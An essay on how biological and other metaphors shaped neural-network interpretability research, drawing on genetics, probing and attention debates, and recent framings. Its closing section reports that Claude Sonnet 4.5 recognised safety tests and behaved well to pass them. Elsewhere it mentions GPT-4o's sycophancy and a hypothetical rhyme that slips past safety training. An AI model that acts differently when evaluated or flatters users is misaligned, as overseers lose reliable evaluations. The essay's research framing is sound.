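"A gene for" a trait began as shorthand for a difference between individuals. In 1910 Morgan found a white-eyed fly among his red-eyed ones and traced the difference to a single gene. Geneticists still call it *white*, after the eye color that results when the gene fails. In a normal fly the gene helps make the eyes red, so anyone who takes the name as a description of its function has it backwards.

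Faults in a single gene cause some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis. Geneticists expected common conditions to involve a handful of genes with moderate effects. When a 1999 study suggested that 15 or more genes might be involved in autism, the number seemed bold, according to *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017).

Researchers studying depression chose candidate genes with a plausible connection to it. The best known is the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes, and that a search for such studies returned more than 1,500 results. The studies' findings seldom agreed. Of five meta-analyses of the most studied variant of the serotonin-transporter gene, three found a statistically significant link with depression and two did not.

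Chance alone could have produced many of the positive findings, as it did with the dead salmon. If researchers tested 200 irrelevant genes once each at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would appear to be linked to depression. Repeating the tests, varying the definition of depression and favoring positive results for publication would add more false positives to the literature.

Richard Border and colleagues tested the approach in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They preregistered analyses of the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, each at least ten times. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people; CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) puts the total at 620,000. They tried several definitions of depression and checked whether a variant mattered only for people who had suffered childhood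 abuse or other adversity. They found no clear evidence linking any of the variants to depression, alone or in combination with adversity. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier associations were probably false positives. Their result shows that plausible accounts of what a gene does had not helped researchers find the genes whose common variants affect the risk of depression. It doesn't rule out that depression is heritable or that serotonin plays a role in it.

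### A hundred thousand small effects

Since about 2006, geneticists have been able to scan variants across the whole genome instead of choosing genes beforehand. A large scan for height found 697 places in the genome with a statistically significant effect, but together these explained only 16% of the variation between people. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height independently. The median variant was associated with a height difference of about 0.14 millimetres.

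They proposed an "omnigenic" model to explain such results. A modest number of core genes affect a trait directly, but the genes active in a cell influence one another so much that nearly all the others, called peripheral genes, have some effect on the core ones. Together, these small effects can account for more of the variation in the trait than the large ones. Suppose a trait has 20 core genes, each with an effect of 1, and 10,000 peripheral genes, each with an effect of 0.1. If their variants are equally common, each gene's contribution to the variation is proportional to the square of its effect. The core genes then contribute 20 in total and the peripheral genes 100, so five-sixths of the inherited variation comes from genes with no direct role in the trait.

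The evidence that effects are spread across the genome is strong. The network explanation is more tentative, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the line between core and peripheral genes may be gradual. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, later turned the proposal into a mathematical model in which weak, indirect effects on gene activity account for most of the heritability.

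As early as 1918, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that a trait affected by many genes, each with a small effect, would vary smoothly across a population, as height does. Plant and animal breeders used this model successfully for decades while human geneticists went on looking for a few important genes. The two groups framed the same subject differently, but breeders also had less need to know which genes were responsible.

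### Junk and function

Most human DNA does not code for proteins. In 1972 the geneticist Susumu Ohno called much of the genome "junk", partly because harmful mutations would accumulate too fast if all of it mattered. Some people soon used the word for DNA without a useful function, and others for all DNA that does not code for proteins. Biologists had known since Jacob and Monod that some non-coding DNA controls genes, so the claim that junk DNA is useless was easy to refute under the second meaning. The genome scans also refute that claim, since Boyle and colleagues report that non-coding variants account for most of the inherited variation in complex traits.

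The word "function" caused an even bigger quarrel. In September 2012 ENCODE, a project with more than 400 scientists, said it had assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the human genome. A stretch of DNA counted as functional if, in at least one type of cell, it was copied into RNA or showed one of several other kinds of biochemical activity. News reports announced the end of junk DNA.

Dan Graur and other evolutionary biologists objected in 2013 that DNA can be active without having a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. They defined functional DNA as DNA that natural selection preserves because of what it does. Most estimates of the share under selection are around 10%. They also pointed out that onions have about five times as much DNA as people, which is hard to explain if nearly all DNA is useful.

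Both percentages can be right, because they measure different things. ENCODE's data were useful regardless of the label, but the announcement overclaimed by using "functional" to mean active, which is what the project had measured, while suggesting that it meant important. In 2014 members of the project published a more careful account, in which biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence each give a different estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

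The biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting random DNA into cells and applying ENCODE's tests to it as a control, which nobody had done at the time of the announcement. Cells would probably copy some of this DNA and attach proteins to some of it, even though it had no evolutionary history and therefore no function in Graur's sense. Researchers who train autoencoders on random networks use the same reasoning.

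### From the gene for a trait to the feature for a concept

Interpretability researchers face the same ambiguity about function when they label a feature "deception" because deceptive passages activate it. This evidence shows when the feature is active, but not whether the model uses it to deceive.

Labelling a component by what goes wrong without it also has problems, as geneticists learned from knockouts, in which they disable a gene and observe the effect on the animal. In 1992 researchers bred mice without MyoD, a gene that can turn other kinds of cells into muscle, and the mice had normal-looking muscles. Mice without a related gene, Myf5, also formed muscle, but mice without both had no skeletal muscle. Either gene can largely compensate for the loss of the other, much as backup heads took over in the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied. Geneticists now routinely disable genes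 in pairs for this reason.

Geneticists can also learn how two genes are related by disabling both. If the genes back each other up, losing both does more harm than the two separate losses added together. If they carry out successive steps of one process, losing both does less harm than that sum, because breaking the second step hardly matters once the first has failed.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes combined ablations in Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in single cells. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. The paper interprets this as redundancy, with each feature carrying a copy of the same information. A geneticist who saw these numbers in a double knockout would be more likely to suspect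 that the genes act at successive steps in a pathway than that they back each other up. Either reading may be right, so calling the result redundancy is premature.

The analogy with many small effects is weaker. Inneratom-ai's count of the neurons that large models need for each token resembles the omnigenic picture. But in attribution graphs, a small share of the nodes accounts for most of the explained behaviour, which may partly reflect how researchers make the graphs.

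Heritability also measures something different from an ablation. It describes why the members of a population differ, so a gene that is identical in everyone contributes nothing to it, even if nobody could live without that gene. An ablation measures how much one network depends on a part for particular inputs. A finding that 100,000 variants affect height is therefore weak evidence about how many parts a model uses to answer a question.

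Genes are also easier to identify consistently than features. Two laboratories that sequence the same stretch of DNA get nearly the same letters, whereas two sparse autoencoders can give different lists of features for the same model. The "depression gene" was a real gene, even though geneticists were wrong about its role in depression. Bacteria and people also have almost the same table of triplets because they share an ancestor, which separately trained networks do not.

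### How geneticists corrected their mistakes

The comma-free code lasted only five years, partly because it implied that UUU could not stand for an amino acid. Once UUU turned out to stand for one, nobody could save the scheme. The candidate-gene hypotheses were much harder to refute. When a study failed to find the expected link, defenders could blame a different population, a different measure of depression or the wrong kind of stress.

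Geneticists dealt with this mainly by changing their procedures. They pooled data from very large numbers of people and tested variants across the genome instead of choosing those with the most plausible story. Such a scan amounts to about a million independent tests, so they divided the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by a million and accepted only results below 0.00000005. They also expected results to replicate in a second sample. The change is still incomplete. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers studies of how single candidate genes interact with exercise, and warns that a large, reliable effect from any one common variant is statistically unlikely.

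Border and colleagues' comparison between the famous genes and all the others can also be made in neural networks. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) describes a similar test on a version of Geneformer with 324 attention heads. The researchers ranked the heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another, the kind of evidence that would lead people to label a head "regulatory". They then measured how well the model predicted the effects of disturbing a gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, a drop too small to distinguish from chance variation. Removing 20 heads picked at random lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The heads that best matched known regulation were,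 if anything, less important to the model's predictions than the randomly chosen ones.

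## Did the metaphors do the steering, or did tools, incentives and community?

Two groups of researchers studied similar neural networks but described them in different words. Comparing the groups is the closest interpretability comes to a controlled test of its metaphors. If the metaphors determined what researchers looked for, the groups should have looked for different things. If the metaphors also caused the overclaims, the group that didn't use them should have made fewer.

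### Two communities

The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it held its first workshop on analysing neural networks in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for its work. The newer group started with image classifiers, where tracing circuits was a real departure from the common saliency methods. It was less of a departure in language research, which the newer group entered in 2021.

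For about two years the groups had little contact. The newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Many had come from outside machine learning because they feared that language models might one day threaten human survival. When they began to publish at academic conferences, language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

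This history explains why "mechanistic" has four senses. Strictly, it describes research that identifies the causal steps between a network's input and its output. More loosely, it covers any research that looks inside a network. It can also mean any work by the newer group, or the whole of interpretability. The third sense reveals little about method because it depends on who did the work. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda used this sense when it counted activation patching (overwriting activations to see what changes) as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique.

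### Grammar in the layers

Language researchers often used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT, a transformer trained partly by filling in missing words. Older language software worked as a pipeline of stages. It labelled the parts of speech, parsed the sentence, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which words referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues took their eight tasks from this pipeline and measured where in BERT the information for each task appeared.

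One of their measures, the "expected layer", comes from giving a probe the first layer, then the first two, and so on. It is the average layer number, weighted by how much each added layer improves the probe's score. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 1.5. If they add 1, 3 and 6 points, it is 2.5. On average, parts of speech came earliest, followed in order by sentence structure, who did what to whom, and which words refer to the same thing.

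The order could have come out differently, so this was a test of the pipeline idea. But a probe can detect only what somebody has labelled, and these labels came from linguistics, so the probes could not have detected any steps BERT used that linguists have no name for.

Individual sentences can also depart from the average order. In one sentence, a baseball player "smoked toronto" in the playoffs. Probes on BERT's early layers identified Toronto as a city. Once probes on later layers identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, they labeled it a team instead. A strict pipeline would not revise an earlier stage's result like this. Tenney and colleagues reported the example themselves, and they warned that finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it. They made a stronger claim in their title than in their text, which is also true of some papers with "microscope" or "thoughts"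 in their publicity.

The two groups found different things in attention heads. Language researchers found heads in BERT that track grammar. Elhage and colleagues, who thought of networks as compiled programs, found induction heads, which copy earlier text and don't match any obvious grammatical concept. This fits the idea that a framing affects what people look for. However, the groups also studied different models, and linguists have years of training and large collections of labelled sentences as well as a vocabulary. Any of these could have led them to grammar.

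### The same troubles without the biology

Although the groups looked for different things, they made similar mistakes. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared several trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with one whose weights were still random. Probes on the random network scored only 3 percentage points below probes on the best trained network at identifying parts of speech, and 8 points below on a more detailed set of grammatical labels.

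When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes only 1% of the labelled examples, the probes did worse on the random network than on every trained one. They suspected that with plenty of examples, a probe could memorise which words occur together and their labels. A further test supported this by showing that the random network's activations were better than any trained network's for identifying neighbouring words. More than six years later, Heap and colleagues found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, whose explanation scores could be about as good for a random transformer as for a trained one.

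Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a second check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might always be number 17. Nothing in a network could represent these random labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On the language model ELMo, a common type of probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored almost the same on real parts of speech, 97.2%, but only 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points.

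The control also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's advantage may come from making words easier to identify. The same could be true of BERT, where Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct before the first layer. They excluded those easy cases when calculating the expected layer, but parts of speech may still come "first" partly because most words have one usual label.

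*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines but objected that the random task in this control is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Control tasks have since spread to the mechanistic interpretability community, and Barez and colleagues include them in their survey of the field.

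The language group's other dispute was about attention. Many text classifiers gave each word a weight and based their answer on the weighted average, and researchers often displayed the weights as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice, which one of them had followed in earlier work. For one negative film review, the classifier put a high weight on "waste", but they found quite different weights, emphasizing "was", that gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction for this review by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

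Different weights can produce the same output because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words. For example, if the activations for "waste" and "was" both have the value 4, their weighted average is 4 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed much better with other measures of a word's importance in a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network.

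Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time, separately from the part of the network that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. When they trained whole models to produce unusual weights, the alternatives were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then passed the weights to a simpler classifier. On medical records of diabetes, the classifier scored 0.75 with the original weights and 0.50 with the alternatives, where 1 is perfect. On records of anaemia, it did equally well with both.

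Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, concluding that attention is a noisy guide to which parts of the input matter. The debate was narrower than the papers' titles suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that it mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers, which, unlike transformers, had a single attention mechanism.

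GPT-2 may not use the alternative circuits that Chen and colleagues found in it, which raises much the same question. The language group had run into this problem without calling anything a circuit, so the word "circuit" is not needed to explain why people mistook one sufficient explanation for the only one.

This counts against blaming the biological metaphors alone, but the language group used metaphors too, such as "pipeline" and "attention", a word from psychology. People who hear that a model "attended to" a word will naturally assume that the word mattered. A group that called the same numbers "mixing weights" might have been slower to treat them as reasons for the model's output. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the cell and microscope metaphors than about metaphor in general.

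### Cheap tools, outlets and motives

Attention weights were also attractive because the model already computed them and they were easy to display as coloured text. Probes took only slightly more work, because linguists had already labelled the data. Tenney and colleagues used standard datasets and public code. With either method, researchers could get a plausible result faster than they could work out a suitable control.

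Language researchers were publishing work on sparse representations by 2018, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a flurry of follow-up work came only after Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders. The underlying idea was similar, so the "dictionary" framing probably doesn't explain the difference. By 2023 the public cared about language models, and a prominent company was promoting the method.

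The growth of the field also fits this explanation. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and attributes the demand to large language models. The main metaphors had been available for years by then. Such counts miss a lot, though. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found only 23 publications for 2024 in an academic database search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", and notes that much of the research appeared on blogs and forums that databases do not cover.

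Some of the researchers had chosen to publish this way. In July 2021 the editors of *Distill*, which had published *Zoom In*, suspended the journal. Their announcement, Distill (2021), which Olah and Cammarata helped draft, argued that most articles would be better self-published. The volunteer editors were exhausted, having spent 50 hours or more on some early articles. They also doubted that ordinary peer review catches many errors, and thought reviewers should focus on controversial and important papers.

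The language group published mainly at reviewed conferences and still had to correct its claims about probes and attention, so this lack of review does not seem enough to explain the overclaims. The language group was not clearly quicker to make corrections, either. About two years passed between the early probing papers of 2016 and Zhang and Bowman's test on a random network, and just over one year between Anthropic's 2023 paper and the similar test by Heap and colleagues. The separation between the two groups probably did more harm. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides to the newer field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily have missed the warnings of 2018 and 2019.

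Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, then gave millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this encouraged established language researchers to adopt the newer group's label and call their own work mechanistic. In such cases the label changed who was interested in the research without necessarily changing the research itself.

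Safety concerns probably influenced the research more than the metaphors did. For example, the hope for a complete list of features came from safety concerns, before "dictionary" became a prominent metaphor. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split among mechanistic interpretability researchers between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one, which wants targeted interventions for particular problems. Both camps inherited the language of features and circuits but now do different research, so their goals must also matter.

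Safety has also remained a motive despite a shortage of results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, could not point to a success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. Potts advised the field to diversify away from safety, but argued that AI researchers "should be as ambitious as biologists", since they built the systems they study. The comparison with biology evidently doesn't depend on the safety motive, at least when it is used as encouragement.

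### Words with two meanings

Incentives can also affect which words people choose. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that AI researchers and companies gain from terms with both a narrow technical meaning and a richer popular one. A speaker benefits from the popular meaning and can retreat to the technical one when challenged, a practice they call "glosslighting".

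One of their examples is "introspection". In some technical work, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model could not work out even from the first model's training data. Most people would take the word to imply a mind that examines itself. Another is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting. Its title says the method "elicits reasoning", but the paper leaves open whether the network is really reasoning.

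McDermott worried in 1976 that programmers would fool themselves with the names they chose. LaCroix and colleagues are more concerned with the public, investors and policymakers. They think no one has to intend the deception, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the ambiguity. This makes their argument fairer to individual researchers but harder to test. If a company calls its tool a microscope in an announcement and explains the approximations in the paper, that fits the argument, but the company may merely want outsiders to understand the tool. Comparing the funding or press coverage of similar papers with plain and vivid titles would help to separate these explanations.

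The argument draws its main examples from talk about what AI systems can do, and it applies unevenly to interpretability. "Circuit" and "dictionary" impress few outsiders, while "thoughts", "biology" and "microscope" have much more popular appeal. "Mechanistic" has a similar appeal among researchers, because in its strict sense it means giving a causal explanation, but it is also used loosely for any study of a model's internals.

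### Verdicts on the five framings

The table applies the four tests for steering: whether the framing came before the search, whether it changed which experiments people ran, whether it led to overclaims, and whether people with another framing looked for something else.

| Framing | Timing | Choice | Overclaim | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Before | Yes: the cat unit, tuning curves | Yes: "knowledge neurons" | Uninformative: both groups used the word |
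| Circuit | Before, for language models; unclear for vision | Probably: tracing how heads combine | Yes: one circuit treated as *the* mechanism | Some difference: language researchers mostly described heads singly |
| Dictionary | After the wish for a complete list | Little: software and safety mattered more | Slight: offered as a conjecture | Little difference: both groups used sparse methods |
| Organism | Unclear | Some: the choice of "model organisms" | Some, mostly in retelling | Little difference: both groups studied training |
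| Microscope | Unclear | Little | Yes, mostly in names and publicity | Little difference: similar errors with probes and attention |

The comparison column is the weakest. It relies heavily on one history, written by two people with a stake in it. Both had published in the older community, and Wiegreffe took part in the attention dispute. The groups also borrowed each other's vocabulary. Language researchers published *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* in 2020, so they were not a clean control group for biological metaphors.

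Whether the circuit metaphor steered research is uncertain for another reason. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact, where earlier studies had described heads one at a time. But Elhage and colleagues used the circuit metaphor alongside a comparison to programs and a new mathematical description of the transformer, and any of these could have drawn attention to the connections between heads. The main evidence that the organism metaphor influenced what researchers chose to study is OpenAI's own explanation of why it concentrated on a few networks, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

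The verdict on the dictionary metaphor depends on publication dates, which could mislead if researchers were already using the comparison in conversation. The evidence that the neuron comparison changed people's experiments is the strongest in the table, because the cat unit and curve detector researchers both credited neuroscience for particular experiments.

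## Can the field choose better comparisons, or do without them?

The neuron comparison led researchers to some of their best experiments and some of their worst labels, so the field could lose something by giving up comparisons altogether. Some critics of the current framings want to compare networks to something else, and others want formal definitions that would make comparisons unnecessary. A group of philosophers would keep the vocabulary but examine the assumptions behind it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have meanwhile put more weight on whether interpretability helps with practical safety problems.

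### Physics instead of biology

A physicist can predict how a gas will respond to heating without tracking any of its molecules, because a few variables such as pressure and temperature summarise what they all do. Some researchers hope to find similar variables for neural networks. They complain that the biological approach adds complexity, because people explain one network by training others, such as sparse autoencoders, and then have to interpret millions of features.

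Mao and colleagues gave this hope some support in 2024. They trained image classifiers with different designs, sizes and training methods, and found that the classifiers' predictions changed along similar paths, which they could describe with a few dimensions. Researchers can also use scaling laws to predict how far a model's loss will fall as it grows, without knowing anything about its parts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis would describe a third regularity of this kind, but much of the evidence for it disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance.

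Critics worry that harmful behaviour depends on details that such variables average away. Suppose a variable has the value 10 on ordinary prompts and 20 on one rhyming sentence that gets past a model's safety training. Over a million prompts that include the rhyme once, the average is 10.00001. Nobody watching the average would notice the rhyme, although it is the event they need to prevent. The critics propose judging a variable by whether people can use it to change the model predictably and with little effort.

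Defenders answer that a general law could guide engineers without describing any particular event. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, rules out perpetual motion even though it doesn't explain how to build an engine. Researchers don't yet have a comparable law for what happens inside neural networks.

The physics and biology framings also overlap. Physicists study abrupt changes, such as freezing, as well as smooth averages. The local learning coefficient that Timaeus tracks is a single number that summarises a whole network, which fits the physics framing, even though the work has become known as embryology.

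### A workspace inside the model

Anthropic's 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens took its comparison from cognitive science. Global workspace theory, first proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as vision, language and movement, that work fast and mostly in isolation. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), conscious access evolved to connect these processors so they could share their expertise. On this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many processors can read. The workspace holds very little, so information must compete to enter it.

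*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* borrows global workspace theory's account of what a workspace does, and much less of its account of how the brain produces one. People can put the contents of the workspace into words, deliberately call them to mind or dismiss them, reason with them step by step, and apply them to whatever task comes up. The contents are only a small part of what the brain is processing at any moment. Anthropic's researchers asked whether some of a language model's representations have the same five properties.

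The researchers started with the ability to put things into words, which they looked for with the Jacobian lens. The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and averaging over many texts separates what a model is generally ready to say from what it happens to say in one context. They then tested these directions for the other four properties and were surprised to find all four. Hugging Face describes a test involving Spanish in which an intervention disrupted the model's explicit reports and flexible reasoning but left its automatic language processing intact.

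The comparison also led to an experiment that researchers would have had little reason to run without it. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better in the original situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens readings, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers suppressed those representations. Without these two results, the extra practice with ethical language could have explained the better behaviour.

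They also explain where the comparison fails. A transformer has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input, and information passes through its layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth. The missing processors matter under Hesse's rule about causes. If the brain has a workspace because isolated processors needed connecting, it gives little reason to expect one in a transformer. Anthropic's researchers offer a separate reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain. They argue that a network is more efficient if it writes an intermediate result once, in a format that many later parts can read.

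The new comparison kept the older assumptions. Because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, many combinations of lens directions can describe the same activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few directions at a time and call the exact number "somewhat arbitrary". Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption of sparsity, and how many entries to allow is just as uncertain.

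The word "workspace" also encourages readers to draw conclusions about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who have long worked on the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and discuss whether Claude has a genuine form of consciousness. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their evidence concerns how the model uses information, but a reader who knows the theory mainly as an account of consciousness could easily mistake that for evidence of experience.

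### Definitions in place of comparisons

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, turns the loose claim that a network works like some program into a test that the network can fail. A researcher writes a simple procedure with named variables and states which parts of the network hold each variable. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces the values in those parts with the values they had on another input, and checks whether the output matches what the procedure would give after the same change.

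The network that measures the contrast between two halves of a picture shows how this works. Suppose somebody claims that its first unit holds the size of the difference between the halves, and that the network outputs this unit's value. For a picture with brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the two units have the activations (2, 0). For a picture with 1 on the left and 5 on the right, they have (0, 4). Replacing the first unit's value for the first picture with its value for the second picture gives (0, 0), so the network outputs 0. The claim is wrong, because if it were true, the network would output 4, the difference between the halves of the second picture.

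If the claim is instead that both units together hold the size of the difference, copying both values gives (0, 4) and an output of 4, as predicted. But this result also fits a rival claim that the two units hold the difference with its sign, here −4, and the network drops the sign afterwards. The test therefore can't show when the network discards the sign.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found a more serious problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that if researchers may use any function, however complicated, to match variables to activations, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every procedure. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched a procedure for completing the sentence about Mary and John, although they could not do the task. Allowing only simple functions, such as linear ones, prevents this. But the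 definition then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and it was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi tried to define the field's goal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They say that a mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, give a causal chain without gaps, and be open to refutation. By this standard, an attribution graph with error nodes would have a gap, and a physics-style law about networks in general would not count as mechanistic. They call an explanation faithful only if it matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its output, so the transcoder that memorised an example in Olah's toy network would fail this test.

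Their account depends on the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, which is close to the assumption behind the comparison with source code. They also conjecture that people can understand the explanations that matter, and treat this as a precondition for the field's success. Stating both assumptions openly has an advantage over using a metaphor because it makes them easier to challenge, though it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

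Hu and colleagues focus more on the steps that lead to an explanation than on defining one. Their November 2026 paper asks researchers to treat the neuron, feature or circuit they study as a hypothesis. People tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, show why this is risky. Scientists could still read task information from the combined activity of the remaining cells after excluding every cell that was individually selective for it, so studying only the selective cells would have missed how the rest carried the information.

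The paper then separates four questions that researchers should ask but often conflate: whether the network uses a piece of information or merely contains it, what job a component does, how the jobs depend on one another, and what stays the same when the network or the task changes. The answer to the last question may lead them to go back and choose a different object. Human vision illustrates the difference between containing information and using it. Researchers can work out what kind of thing a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

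Hu and colleagues took these questions from the history of neuroscience, so they are still relying on a comparison. But they use it as a source of warnings, and a warning such as "check whether the network uses this" is worth following even if brains and networks have little in common. The paper lacks a stopping rule. A researcher can always revisit the choice of object again, and none of the principles specifies how much contrary evidence should make someone give up on features or circuits.

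### Keep the words and question them

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call for philosophers to work alongside interpretability researchers and examine terms such as "mechanism" and "representation". They also question the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato that Sharkey and colleagues use. It suggests that a network, like an animal's body, has one natural set of parts, whatever anyone wants to know about it.

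Williams and colleagues argue that this affects how researchers interpret results. When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, researchers take this as a sign that the true features are still missing. Biologists don't expect a single correct level. They may study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ, a cell or a molecule, and each can be part of a mechanism. The best level depends on the purpose, so Williams and colleagues would judge a set of features by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for a particular use.

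That is a good answer to the problem of features that split, but it doesn't cover everything that went wrong with dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders learned different features even though they had the same purpose and differed only in their random starting weights. If researchers excuse every disagreement between methods as another legitimate perspective, they can't discover that a method is bad.

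Their work on the word "feature" is more immediately useful. Researchers use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. This distinction clarifies some of the field's disputes. Olah and Cammarata's old and new accounts of unit 4e:55 concern the same vehicle but differ on whether its content is cats and cars or V shapes. The argument over neurons and dictionaries is mainly about vehicles.

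Philosophers also disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. A unit that responds to cats might represent cats or just cat-shaped things, and which one it represents may depend on what activates it, what it causes, or both. Researchers could make sense of the neuron that promotes the word "John" only when they considered both its causes and its effects. A researcher who had asked beforehand which of the two determines content might have measured both from the start.

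Williams and colleagues reject the idea that studying behaviour is an inferior alternative to looking inside a model. Behaviour shows which phenomena need explaining, and the pattern of a model's mistakes can rule out some algorithms before anyone examines its internals. The microscope comparison encourages people to undervalue this evidence, since a microscope is for things nobody can see from outside.

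### Judging the work by tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of behaviour for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues published on 1 December 2025, the team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for problems the researchers expect later.

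Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than anything the field had got from sparse autoencoders. The researchers did not need to understand most of what was happening inside the model.

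Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working with autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations for a given degree of sparsity. Looking back, they could not say what a lower error meant unless it reached zero. They learned more from tests on practical tasks, even though classifiers built from dictionary entries did poorly in them.

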